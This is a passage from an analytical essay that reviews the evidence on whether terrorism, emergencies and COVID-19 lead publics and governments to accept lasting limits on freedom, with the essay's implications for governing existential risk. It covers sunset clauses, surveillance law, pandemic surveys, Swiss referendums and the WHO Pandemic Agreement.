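The effects of one attack in one country could easily be unusual. In *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (2023), Godefroidt combined about 325 studies, conducted between 1985 and 2020 on more than 400,000 people. She found that terrorism is associated with more hostility towards outgroups, more conservative political views and a rally effect, which is a short rise in support for the government at the start of a crisis. All three associations were statistically significant but small. Researchers usually call a correlation of about 0.1 small, and one of that size would account for only about 1 per cent of the differences between people's attitudes.

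Results varied widely around the average. Effects were stronger in studies of Islamist violence, studies in the United States or Israel, and studies that compared people at a single moment. The American experience after 2001 is thus probably a poor guide to how other democracies react. Comparisons at a single moment also mix the effect of an attack with differences that existed before it, so their stronger results suggest that the true effect may be somewhat below the average.

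A natural experiment deals with this problem by treating an unplanned event as if it were randomly assigned. In *Islamist Terrorism Continues to Affect Political Attitudes*, Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez (2022) used the London Bridge attacks of June 2017 and November 2019. Each came shortly before a British general election, when thousands of people a day were entering their political opinions into an online tool for comparing the parties. Because users did not know an attack was coming, those who filled it in the day before should on average resemble those who filled it in the day after. Support for restrictive security policies was higher after both attacks.

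That is good evidence that attacks cause the change. It also counts against the idea that Western publics have grown used to such attacks and stopped reacting. Germann and colleagues later examined that idea in *Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?* However, people chose when to use the tool, and an attack might have attracted different users. The 2017 comparison may also understate the effect, because a bomb had killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester twelve days before the London Bridge attack, and some people who answered before London Bridge had presumably already reacted to Manchester. The rise was measured over a few days before an election, so it doesn't show how long the change lasts.

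The evidence supports a weak form of the second part of the claim. Attacks make some people more willing to accept limits, and a shock as large as the 2001 attacks can briefly produce a majority in favour of the idea. But some people accept limits before an attack, and many still oppose particular limits after one. About three in ten Americans already thought some sacrifice of civil liberties necessary in 1996, and two months after the 2001 attacks most still opposed warrantless searches.

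### Laws that last longer than fear

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks. The House had passed it by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. Some of its proposals were years old. After the Oklahoma City bombing, President Clinton had asked for "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one telephone to another, but Congress removed them from the bill. The 2001 attacks reopened the policy window, and officials had a text ready, much as Kingdon's theory predicts.

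The UN Security Council acted even faster, passing Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001. The resolution ordered every member state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and set up a committee to monitor compliance. This is evidence against the view that fear always fades before countries can agree on anything. But the Council already existed and had the power to bind UN member states, so nobody had to ratify a treaty. A new body for existential risk would not start with that advantage.

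The PATRIOT Act contained sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to end in 2005. In 2006 Congress made fourteen permanent and gave the other two a new expiry date. One of those two, section 215, let the government demand business records, and the NSA used it to collect the records of nearly all Americans' telephone calls. Congress renewed it repeatedly and stopped the bulk collection only in 2015, two years after Snowden exposed it. The provision lapsed in March 2020, more than eighteen years after the attacks and about eighteen years after most respondents to Gallup's question had gone back to putting liberty first.

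Repeal needs a new majority, which is hard to assemble. Agencies build their work around their powers and warn that losing them would be dangerous. If a legislator votes for repeal, voters will blame her for the next attack and hardly notice the privacy she restored. People may also think the law works. In the 2003 round of Davis and Silver's interviews, 62 per cent thought the PATRIOT Act would increase their security against terrorists. In 2004, 58 per cent still thought so, even though more respondents than in 2003 believed it would reduce their civil liberties.

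Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies intercept the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, has run short of the votes it needs for renewal. KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) reports nearly 350,000 targets a year. Some of them correspond with Americans, so the government acquires those Americans' messages too. The power grew out of a programme that Bush secretly authorised after the 9/11 attacks and that journalists exposed in 2005. Congress authorised it by law in 2008 and extended it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, with the last extension running to April 2026.

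In April 2026, House leaders tried and failed to renew the FISA surveillance program, first for five years and then for 18 months. Congress instead passed a stopgap extension, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (2026). On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the program for three more years, without the warrant requirement that critics in both parties had wanted for almost two decades. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reported that the Senate declined to proceed on 5 June, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats.

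By then the argument was as much about who would run the intelligence agencies as about the surveillance power itself. Congress had reportedly been close to renewing section 702 for three years when President Trump said he would put Bill Pulte, a political ally with no intelligence experience, in charge of the agencies. According to Engadget's *Congress lets decades-old spying law lapse amid Trump's controversial DNI nomination*, Democrats feared that Pulte would use the intercepted information for political or personal purposes. The House rejected even a short extension by 218 votes to 198, and in June section 702 lapsed for the first time since 2008.

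Interception continued after Section 702 lapsed because existing court orders allow it until 17 March 2027 (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). In November 2026 Jay Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, but he wanted a renewal before internet companies began refusing to comply (hearing summarised in Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were then pressing for a renewal before the newly elected Congress met, while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics insisted on a warrant requirement.

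The power continued for more than two decades after the public's alarm had faded, and for several months after its legal authority had expired. Distrust of the people who would hold the power finally stopped its renewal, as one would expect from Davis and Silver's results, although legislators rather than voters made the decision.

### The ratchet effect

The American economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known general argument that powers outlast crises. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that American government grows through a ratchet effect. After a war or a depression, it stays larger than it would have been without the crisis, and the next expansion starts from that larger size. For example, federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of national output in 1940 to about 43 per cent in 1944, then fell to about 11 per cent by 1948.

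Higgs cared more about authority than about money, because a government can take on vast new powers without spending much. He argued that it keeps them for several reasons. Officials and the groups that gain from a programme defend it, and courts that accept a measure in wartime create a precedent. The public also gets used to things it once found intolerable. Higgs considered this the most important change because it makes the next expansion easier. In 1933 President Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a law that Congress had passed in 1917 to stop trade with wartime enemies.

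Higgs argued that a crisis does not automatically expand government. During the severe depression of the 1890s, the federal government refused most demands to intervene, which he attributed to a belief in limited government that leaders and much of the public still shared.

Critics object that long-term growth in government can look like a ratchet. Governments also grew because countries became richer, populations aged and voters wanted pensions and schools. Sweden stayed neutral in both world wars and still built a larger state than the United States. Wartime expansion can reverse almost completely. In 1948, US government spending as a share of output was only slightly above its level before the country entered the Second World War.

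The objection is stronger for civil liberties. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that nobody has shown a convincing mechanism by which emergencies permanently reduce freedom. If each war had left Americans a little less free, they should have become steadily less free during the twentieth century, but in most respects they became freer. The US government imprisoned critics of the First World War, but the courts later protected such speech far more strongly. Britain did abolish its wartime identity cards, though not until 1952, seven years after the Second World War ended.

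The critics are probably right that Higgs's ratchet is not a general law. It fits particular statutes and agencies better than it fits freedom as a whole, and it fits secret powers best, because people can't demand the return of a freedom they don't know they have lost. Anyone who hopes that a fright will lead to lasting institutions against existential risk needs something like the ratchet to be true, since public opinion alone fades too quickly to sustain them. But the ratchet would preserve a bad institution just as well.

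### Emergency powers and democratic decline

Emergency powers let leaders bypass some of the usual checks, but only while a declared crisis lasts. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one.

A relative increase like this can sound more alarming than it is. For illustration, if a democracy had a 4 per cent chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, the increase would raise that to 7 per cent. Most states of emergency would still end with democracy intact. But the extra risk would be considerable over several years, or across many countries that all reacted to the same global scare.

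The harder problem is reverse causation, because a leader who already means to dismantle democracy has a reason to declare an emergency. Indira Gandhi declared one in India in June 1975, less than two weeks after a court had voided her election to parliament. Turkey's government ruled under a state of emergency for two years after the failed coup of 2016, but many observers thought its democracy had been declining for years before that. In such cases the emergency may be more a means of weakening democracy than the cause of its decline. A third factor, such as a civil war or an economic collapse, could also lead to an emergency declaration and independently damage democracy.

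Natural disasters provide a little more evidence about the effects of emergency powers, because governments can't cause earthquakes. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared emergency provisions in constitutions around the world. They found worse effects on basic human rights where governments could declare an emergency more easily. They also found that natural disasters of a given severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. This doesn't settle the question either, because countries with different constitutions differ in many other ways, but it weakens the argument that a strong executive at least saves lives.

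Perhaps the safest reading is that emergency powers do the most damage where democracy is already weak or its leader already hostile to it. That is little comfort for proposals that would have to cover the whole world. (India's voters, incidentally, threw Gandhi out when she finally held an election in 1977.)

### When safety justifies authority

In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2022), the political theorist Ross Mittiga argues that drastic powers could be legitimate if only they could contain a grave danger. He distinguishes foundational legitimacy, which depends on whether a government can keep its people safe, from contingent legitimacy, which depends on whether it rules in acceptable ways, usually democratically and with respect for rights. A government can achieve both in normal times, but they may conflict in an emergency. Mittiga holds that safety then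 comes first, because people whose lives are not secure can't enjoy their rights. He considers climate change a threat of this kind.

His argument is conditional, and its critics often miss his conclusion that people who want to avoid authoritarian rule should act before the crisis, while milder measures can still work. If he is right, waiting for a catastrophe to persuade the public is about the worst strategy for anyone who values freedom, because the delay itself would create the case for harsher rule.

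The argument's weak point is its inference that danger justifies authoritarian power. On this view, such power is legitimate only if it makes people safer than democratic power would, and little in the record of authoritarian governments suggests that they protect the climate or the public better. Someone also has to decide when the emergency begins and ends. Unlike a war, which ends with a surrender, a danger that lasts for centuries could justify emergency rule for just as long.

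Jonathan Sumption, a historian and former judge of Britain's Supreme Court, sets a much higher threshold for emergency powers. He accepts that total war, when a nation's survival is at stake, can justify almost any power, but he thinks lesser dangers cannot, and he opposed lockdowns on that ground. In May 1940, with France collapsing, Parliament took a single day to give the government control over all persons and property. Even then the government made mistakes, including interning thousands of refugees from the Nazis as enemy aliens.

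Sumption's distinction is attractive but hard to apply to existential risk. Human extinction would be worse than any war, which puts it on the side where drastic powers are allowed. But in 1940 anyone could see the German army, whereas a warning about a future technology may rest on a disputed estimate of a small probability. If the severity of the worst outcome were enough, a government could claim wartime powers forever by citing a hypothetical catastrophe. If it had to wait until people could see the danger, the powers might come too late, as Giddens feared for climate change. Bostrom would scale the response to the probability, which avoids both extremes but requires an estimate that people trust.

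In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp use the term "response risk" for the danger that an attempt to prevent a catastrophe does more harm than the catastrophe itself would. For example, a system that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Surveillance and emergency rule have a similar defect, and Cremer and Kemp want democratic checks on those who would design such measures, a small group whose values most of the world may not share.

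A permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe by the field's definition. Suppose a surveillance system halved a 2 per cent risk of extinction this century but carried a 1.5 per cent risk of turning into a permanent worldwide tyranny. Total existential risk would then rise from 2 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. If the risk of tyranny were 0.5 per cent, the total would fall to about 1.5 per cent. The case for or against such a system depends almost entirely on the real probabilities, which nobody knows.

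Inaction also carries response risk, a point that people who use the concept sometimes overlook. If a refusal to act early leads to disaster and then panic, the measures that follow may be worse than anything proposed in calmer times. Mittiga can agree with Cremer and Kemp on this, despite their different starting points.

### Sunset clauses and legislative review

The usual safeguards on emergency powers are sunset clauses, which make the powers expire, and oversight by legislators in the meantime. Sunset clauses have a mixed record. Eight days after bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people in November 1974, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, initially for six months. Britain renewed or replaced it for 25 years and then passed a permanent law. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times and ended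 it two years later, but only after moving several of its powers into ordinary law.

Sunset clauses may make the original law harsher, because legislators who would reject a permanent power will accept a temporary one. Members of Congress who had doubts about the PATRIOT Act could tell themselves that its boldest provisions would end in 2005.

But expiry dates have sometimes worked. After suicide bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005, Tony Blair's government asked for power to hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge. Polls showed public support. The House of Commons rejected the proposal by 322 votes to 291 and allowed 28 days, subject to yearly renewal, and in 2011 a new government let the limit fall back to 14. In the United States, section 215 lapsed in 2020 and section 702 in 2026. In each case, somebody with power had come to distrust the measure or the people using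 it, and could end it simply by not renewing it.

Review has worked less well without an automatic deadline. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency that a president has declared, but for about four decades Congress largely ignored this duty. A 1983 Supreme Court decision made ending an emergency harder, because Congress now needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to build a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution.

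The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger version in *Before the Next Attack* (2006). Emergency powers would lapse every couple of months unless legislators renewed them, and each renewal would need a larger majority, rising to 80 per cent. A minority could then end an emergency it no longer thought justified. South Africa's constitution has a milder rule: a simple majority can extend a state of emergency once, and any further extension takes 60 per cent. Too few cases exist to show how well such rules hold up in a severe crisis, and a leader whose party held enough seats could meet either threshold.

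An effective sunset clause creates a problem specific to existential risk. Powers used against wartime enemies and terrorist groups can sensibly expire because wars end and terrorist groups often do too. But if a technology lets a few people destroy civilisation, the protection must continue because the knowledge of how to build it will remain. The legislature would have to renew the measures for as long as the technology exists, including in decades when nothing has gone wrong and voters have forgotten why people feared it.

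## Restrictions on freedom during COVID-19

In the spring of 2020 governments limited ordinary people's lives far more than any anti-terrorism law had. By early April they had told or asked about half of humanity to stay at home, according to a count by the news agency AFP. In many democracies it was illegal to open a restaurant, hold a large funeral or visit a friend indoors. Most people put up with this, at least for a while. That makes the pandemic the largest recent case of voters accepting limits on themselves, and not just on suspects, foreigners or laboratories.

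COVID-19 was a small disaster by the standards of writers on existential risk. The World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years. That is roughly 0.2 per cent of the world's population, compared with the 15 per cent in Bostrom's definition of civilizational devastation.

### What people said they would give up

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) is based on about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. Most came from a weekly consumer survey that ran in 13 countries, including Australia, India, Japan, Sweden and the United States, from the end of March 2020 to January 2021. In March and April 2020, 13,352 people in China, France, Germany, Italy, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States answered a longer questionnaire.

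In the main question, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that they were willing to sacrifice their own rights and freedoms "during a crisis like the current one" for the health and well-being of the whole society. The researchers counted a rating of 6 or more as willing. At the start of the pandemic, 77 per cent of respondents were willing on average. The share was 83 per cent in China, about 61 per cent in the United States and 42 per cent in Japan.

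The wording made it easy to say yes, both because people tend to agree with survey statements and because it mentioned a noble purpose without naming the freedom they would lose. Support was lower when the questions were more specific, but most restrictions still had a majority. Over the whole weekly survey, 61 per cent of respondents would let the government control the media during such a crisis, and 57 per cent would suspend democratic procedures to give their leader more power.

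Alsan and colleagues also asked how many lives each policy would have to save, out of every 100 people who would otherwise have died of COVID-19, before respondents would support it. The average answer was 43 for official advice to stay at home, 49 for tracking the phones of infected people, 52 for arresting people who went out without permission and 55 for tracking everybody's phones. A requirement of 43 is oddly high for mere advice. The ranking of the policies is more believable than the numbers, because all the averages are close to the middle of the scale and many respondents may have picked a middling number without much thought.

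To check whether the survey answers were connected with behaviour, the researchers let people decide whether to donate $1,000 of research money to groups that defend privacy, press freedom and democracy, and whether to advertise petitions against lockdowns, curfews and vaccine mandates. These choices correlated strongly with people's survey answers, although it is easier to show commitment by donating research money than by donating one's own.

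### Who was least willing

People with less money and education were less willing to give up rights. In the longer survey, the poorest quarter of respondents were 14 percentage points less willing than the richest quarter, and people without a college degree were 7 points less willing than graduates. In the weekly survey, people with below-median incomes were less willing in every country except Spain. Differences in worry about the virus did not explain these gaps.

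Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans to give up rights, even though the virus killed them at a higher rate. Alsan and colleagues suggest that a group that fought long for its rights, and has few other ways to influence politics, understands the danger of surrendering them. Davis and Silver found the same reluctance among Black Americans after the 2001 terrorist attacks. In South Korea, people who had fled the North during the Korean War, or whose close relatives had, were much less willing to give up rights than other South Koreans.

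Supporters of the party in power were 4 points more willing than other people to accept restrictions, and those who distrusted the media were 5 points less willing. These gaps are small compared with the overall majorities, but they could matter a great deal for a permanent institution. If a government restricts freedom for years, half the country will sometimes have voted against it, and the poor will usually find it hardest to adapt, partly because working from home is easier with a spare room and a salary.

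### How much fear mattered

In almost every country, people who were more worried about health were more willing to give up rights. Someone one standard deviation more worried than average (more worried than roughly five people in six) was 11 percentage points more likely to be willing. But worried people may differ from calm ones in other ways, so Alsan and colleagues looked for changes in worry that had an outside cause.

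The researchers used weekly changes in COVID-19 deaths within each region to estimate how much a large rise in worry would change people's answers. A local surge in deaths made residents more worried, and the researchers assumed that, once they had accounted for lockdowns and several other influences, the surge affected attitudes to civil liberties only through that worry. The table also shows the overall effect of deaths on those answers.

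| What people would accept | Willing, on average | Estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in worry | Direct effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in local deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrificing their own rights | 75% | 10.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Government control of the media | 61% | 17.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Weaker privacy protections | 57% | 12.9 points | 1.0 points |
| Suspending democratic procedures | 57% | 22.9 points | 1.9 points |

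(The measure of deaths is the logarithm of the weekly death rate.)

A surge in deaths increased worry only slightly and changed the minds of one or two people in a hundred, even though worry itself appears to have large effects. This is good evidence that danger makes some people more willing to accept limits, but weak evidence that disasters create the willingness, because a large majority was willing even where few people were dying. The study has no survey from before the pandemic, so it cannot show how many of that majority would have said the same in 2019.

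The researchers also ran an experiment in the longer survey, in every country except China. Half the respondents, chosen at random, saw screens explaining how fast the virus could spread, how it could overwhelm hospitals and how distancing could slow it. The screens increased worry by about an eighth of a standard deviation. From this, Alsan and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in worry would make people 16 points more willing to sacrifice their own rights and 22 points more likely to want a link to a contact-tracing app. The screens therefore raised these figures by only about 2 and 3 points.

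Fear may not fully explain even this small change, because the screens also told people that restrictions work. People could become more willing to accept an app because they understand what it is for. If so, the result is encouraging for campaigners who want to explain a danger before it arrives. The information had no detectable effect on whether people would accept limits on movement, the central restriction of the period, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

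Between March and mid-June 2020, as cases and worry fell, willingness to sacrifice rights fell by up to a fifth of a standard deviation, roughly as one would expect if acceptance depends partly on fear. But the decline was modest, and willingness averaged 75 per cent over the whole ten months, close to where it began. It outlasted the initial shock, though the survey ended before most people could get a vaccine and before the most bitter arguments about certificates and mandates.

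### Choosing between restrictions

Simple agreement questions don't show which tradeoffs people would accept. In a conjoint experiment, or the closely related discrete-choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between packages that differ in several ways, and researchers infer from their choices how much each feature matters to them. Shelby Reed, Juan Marcos Gonzalez and F. Reed Johnson (2020) ran such an experiment with nearly 6,000 American adults in *Willingness to Accept Tradeoffs Among COVID-19 Cases, Social-Distancing Restrictions, and Economic Impact*. The packages combined different infection risks, reopening dates and economic losses.

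American respondents fell into four rough groups. About 36 per cent would accept hardly any extra risk of infection, and another 26 per cent strongly preferred to delay reopening. A quarter gave priority to economic recovery, while 13 per cent wanted businesses open at once almost regardless of the risk. Most respondents favoured caution, but nearly two in five did not, and even the smallest group was large enough to sustain many protests.

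In *Enforcement May Crowd Out Voluntary Support for COVID-19 Policies* (2021), Katrin Schmelz surveyed Germans and found that they were less willing to go along with measures if the government enforced them than if it strongly recommended them, especially if they distrusted the government. The difference was large for vaccination and contact-tracing apps and much smaller for limits on contacts, perhaps because people accept rules more readily when they can see whether others are breaking them.

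People's behaviour during the pandemic is hard to interpret because both the law and fear of the virus affected it. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2021) used mobile phone data to compare American businesses in the same area but on different sides of a county or state border, where different rules applied. Visits fell by about 60 per cent, but legal restrictions accounted for only about 7 percentage points of the fall. People mostly stayed away because they were afraid of catching the virus.

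This makes the lockdowns weaker evidence that people will sacrifice their freedom. A customer who has already stopped going to restaurants gives up little when the government closes them. People would give up more under a limit meant to prevent a future catastrophe, because they would have to stop doing things that still seemed safe.

### Whether lockdowns or the outbreak raised trust

In early 2020, support for governments rose in much of Europe. Researchers disagreed about whether people were rewarding them for acting or rallying round them out of fear. A brave politician could impose restrictions early if voters reward them, but would have to wait for the danger to become obvious if voters rally only when frightened.

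Bol, Giani and colleagues (2020) argued in *The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support* that people were rewarding governments for acting. They happened to be running an online survey in 15 western European countries in March 2020, when seven of those countries began national lockdowns: Austria, Denmark, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. The people who answered just before a lockdown began and those who answered just after closely resembled each other, except that the second group had seen their government impose one.

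Bol and colleagues found that support for the leader's party was about 4 points higher after the lockdowns began. Trust in government and satisfaction with democracy were each higher by about 3 per cent of the scale, while people's left-right position did not change. They found no clear link between support and the number of deaths, and no similar increase after governments closed schools or workplaces. They concluded that citizens had understood the need for lockdowns and rewarded those who imposed them.

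In *Political trust during the Covid‐19 pandemic*, Schraff (2021) used a Dutch household survey from the same month and reached the opposite conclusion. Trust had already been rising before the Dutch lockdown. Once he allowed for a nonlinear trend, the lockdown effect disappeared, but the link between infections and trust remained. As the virus spread, people's views of the economy and their trust in other people also predicted their trust in politics less well. He saw this as a sign that people were relying less on their usual judgements because they were anxious.

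Schraff has the better argument for the Netherlands. Bol and colleagues controlled for a linear daily trend, but infections were growing exponentially, and fitting a straight line to a steepening curve can produce a false jump near the end. They also measured the outbreak by deaths, which lag behind infections by weeks. However, one month of evidence from one country can't settle the question for all seven countries. Lockdowns and infections arrived together almost everywhere, which makes their effects very hard to separate.

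A longer study suggests that Germans' response to restrictions changed over time. In *From rally to reality*, Zoch and Wamsler (2024) followed about 21,000 Germans from 2017 to 2022 and compared each person's trust in the government with their earlier answers. Trust was higher throughout 2020 and into early 2021, then fell significantly in 2021 and 2022. Infection rates explained little of this, but stricter policies were associated with falling trust later in the pandemic.

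All these studies measured support for governments and institutions, not acceptance of limits on freedom. A German who stopped trusting ministers in 2022 may have thought they were doing too much, doing too little or handling the pandemic badly.

### Three Swiss votes

Swiss voters decided on pandemic laws in binding referendums, which are much better evidence than surveys. Parliament passed the COVID-19 Act in September 2020 as urgent legislation that took effect at once. Opponents of such a law can force a vote on it by collecting 50,000 signatures, and they did so three times. Each referendum was on either the act itself or a set of amendments to it.

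| Date | What a yes vote kept in force | Turnout | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2021 | The original act, covering financial aid and some special government powers | 60% | 60% |
| 28 November 2021 | Amendments that included the legal basis for COVID certificates | 66% | 62% |
| 18 June 2023 | An extension of some provisions to the middle of 2024 | 42% | 62% |

The November 2021 vote was the hardest test. For two months, adults had needed a certificate of vaccination, recovery or a negative test to eat inside a restaurant or go to a gym. Opponents called this discrimination and campaigned loudly against it, and turnout was among the highest for any Swiss referendum in decades. The law still passed easily, and only two of the 26 cantons, Schwyz and Appenzell Innerrhoden, rejected it.

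The first vote is weaker evidence about attitudes to freedom, because the original act mainly authorised money for struggling firms and workers. The government could already close shops under earlier epidemic legislation. A voter who hated lockdowns could sensibly have approved the act to protect her wages. The laws were also already in force, which probably increased support for them, since voting no meant ending arrangements that people relied on.

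Even so, the results contradict the idea that public consent collapses as soon as the panic is over. The yes vote barely moved between 2021 and June 2023, a month after the WHO had declared the global emergency over. What changed was how many people cared enough to vote. Those who voted yes made up about 41 per cent of all eligible voters in November 2021 and about 26 per cent in 2023. (By 2023 the certificate had also disappeared from daily life, so saying yes cost very little.)

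Swiss voters had already approved a new Epidemics Act in September 2013, also by 60 per cent. It let the federal government restrict gatherings and make vaccination compulsory for certain groups in a serious outbreak. Opponents had campaigned hard against compulsory vaccination. The SARS outbreak of 2003 and the swine flu pandemic of 2009 had exposed weaknesses in the old law, but neither had been a catastrophe in Switzerland. The Swiss therefore accepted emergency health powers in calm times by about the same majority as during the pandemic. Few voters can have imagined in 2013 how the government would use these powers seven years later, but most still supported it after it had used them.

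### What the lockdowns say about pessimism

The Australian philosopher Russell Blackford asked at the end of 2021 whether the pandemic had disproved Persson and Savulescu's view that people in rich democracies will not accept large sacrifices. His essay, *Global Challenges in the Time of COVID-19*, appeared in the American humanist magazine *Free Inquiry*. He recalled that Australians strongly supported lockdowns in early 2020 and, if anything, demanded them before the government was ready. People in many other countries accepted harsh measures too. This looked like evidence against Persson and Savulescu.

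Blackford then partly withdrew the objection. The more infectious Delta variant had brought new lockdowns that lasted far longer than politicians had first suggested. There were angry and sometimes violent demonstrations in Australian cities, and conspiracy theories about vaccines had spread. He concluded that social consensus for sacrifice may eventually break down even when the harm is physical and obvious.

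He was right to hesitate, because COVID-19 was an immediate danger to people's own families. Persson and Savulescu think human morality handles that kind of danger best, so accepting a lockdown to protect one's family hardly tests their pessimism. Governments also paid many people to stay at home, and nearly everyone expected the restrictions to end. The protests are a weaker reason to hesitate, since demonstrators can be a noisy minority, as the Swiss results show.

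New Zealand is better evidence against the view that publics accept limits on freedom only after catastrophe. Its government imposed one of the world's strictest lockdowns on 25 March 2020, four days before the country's first COVID-19 death. That October, the governing Labour Party won half the vote and the first outright majority since the country adopted proportional representation. New Zealanders accepted severe limits before the disaster reached them because they could see what was happening in Italy.

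That supports a weaker claim, that people must see a catastrophe, but need not suffer one, before they accept limits on freedom. For existential risk, this helps only if the danger strikes one place well before it reaches others. An engineered disease might do so, but a nuclear war between the great powers would leave few untouched countries with time to learn from it.

In some places the restrictions produced a backlash that outlasted them. By September 2021, at least 26 American states had passed laws permanently weakening officials' power to protect public health, according to Kaiser Health News. Some of these laws stopped local health officers from closing businesses or requiring masks. Many legislators had concluded from the pandemic that they should restrain the officials who managed it. Contrary to Higgs's ratchet, the crisis left those officials with less power to respond to the next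 one.

### International rules after the pandemic

A national lockdown restricts citizens' freedom but leaves the state's sovereignty intact. Surveys gave little reason to expect that support for lockdowns would lead to support for giving up national sovereignty. Zoch and Wamsler describe an Italian study that followed the same people from 2019 to 2022. It found that trust in parties and parliament rose sharply for a short time, but trust in supranational institutions showed no similar rise.

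Governments nevertheless tried to write new rules. In March 2021 more than twenty national leaders called for a pandemic treaty, and the WHO's members began negotiating the following year. They missed their deadline of May 2024 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. In the committee vote, 124 countries supported the agreement, none opposed it and 11 abstained, including Italy, Poland and Russia.

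The WHO Pandemic Agreement asks countries to prepare national plans, watch for diseases that spread from animals to people, and help poorer countries make their own medicines. Even after COVID-19, governments did not give the WHO power over how they respond to a pandemic, and they remain free to ignore its advice. The text states that WHO staff cannot order a country to change its laws, ban travellers, require vaccinations or impose lockdowns. Negotiators included this statement partly because opponents in several countries had claimed for years that the treaty would allow such orders.

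Negotiators left the most valuable bargain for an annex. Under the proposed system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, which companies need to make tests and vaccines. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it free and the rest at affordable prices. Poorer countries had shared information about new variants and then waited months for vaccines, so they wanted firm guarantees. Countries with large drug industries worried that heavy obligations would discourage companies from taking part.

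When the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the agreement, it asked negotiators to finish the annex by its May 2026 meeting. No country can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it. Kingdon's policy window had been closing for some time when the Assembly set that date. Several of the leaders had lost office in the five years since their appeal.

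A less famous reform, to the International Health Regulations, moved faster. These are binding rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks. Members had wanted to modernise them since 1995, but progress was slow until SARS frightened governments in 2003, and they adopted a revised version in 2005. In June 2024 they amended the regulations again. They created a new level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the rules, and set up a mechanism to help poorer countries find money. Governments can still refuse to follow the WHO's recommendations in an emergency.

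These amendments took effect in September 2025 for every country that had not objected. They succeeded in large part because a government could accept them by doing nothing, whereas most treaties need signatures and often a parliamentary vote. The amendments are good evidence that a disaster can lead to lasting international rules. But most voters never noticed them, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the public would agree to give up sovereignty.

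In July 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, formally rejected the amendments as a threat to American sovereignty. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump had already ordered the country to leave the WHO and stop taking part in the treaty talks. The withdrawal took effect a year later, and the WHO lost its largest government donor.

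Trump justified the US withdrawal from the WHO partly by its handling of COVID-19. The same pandemic was therefore used to argue both for stronger international rules and for leaving the organization that would run them. The American public as a whole can't fairly be blamed for the withdrawal, since few people choose a president for his views on the WHO. But Trump clearly did not expect voters to punish him for leaving, and there is little sign that they have.

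### Money for the next pandemic

Spending on preparedness is a fairer test of whether governments remembered the pandemic, because it restricts nobody's freedom and costs little compared with another pandemic. The WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that poorer countries needed about $10.5 billion a year in extra international funding to prepare for future pandemics. The World Bank set up a Pandemic Fund that year to help fill the gap, and donors gave it about $2 billion in its first two years. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, asked governments and foundations for $3.5 billion in March 2022 and raised about $1.5 billion.

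American plans to prepare for pandemics shrank further. In September 2021 President Biden's advisers proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on faster vaccines, better tests and stronger disease surveillance, but Congress never passed the plan. In March 2022, while COVID-19 was still killing over a thousand Americans a day, congressional leaders removed $15.6 billion for the COVID-19 response from a spending bill because members could not agree on how to pay for it. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology used in the COVID-19 vaccines that were developed fastest.

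Governments did make one change that could last. In 2022 the WHO's members agreed to raise their compulsory contributions gradually, so that the organisation would depend less on donors who choose what their money pays for. They approved another 20 per cent increase in May 2025. At the same meeting, with the United States withdrawing from the WHO, they cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

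## Weather disasters and support for climate policy

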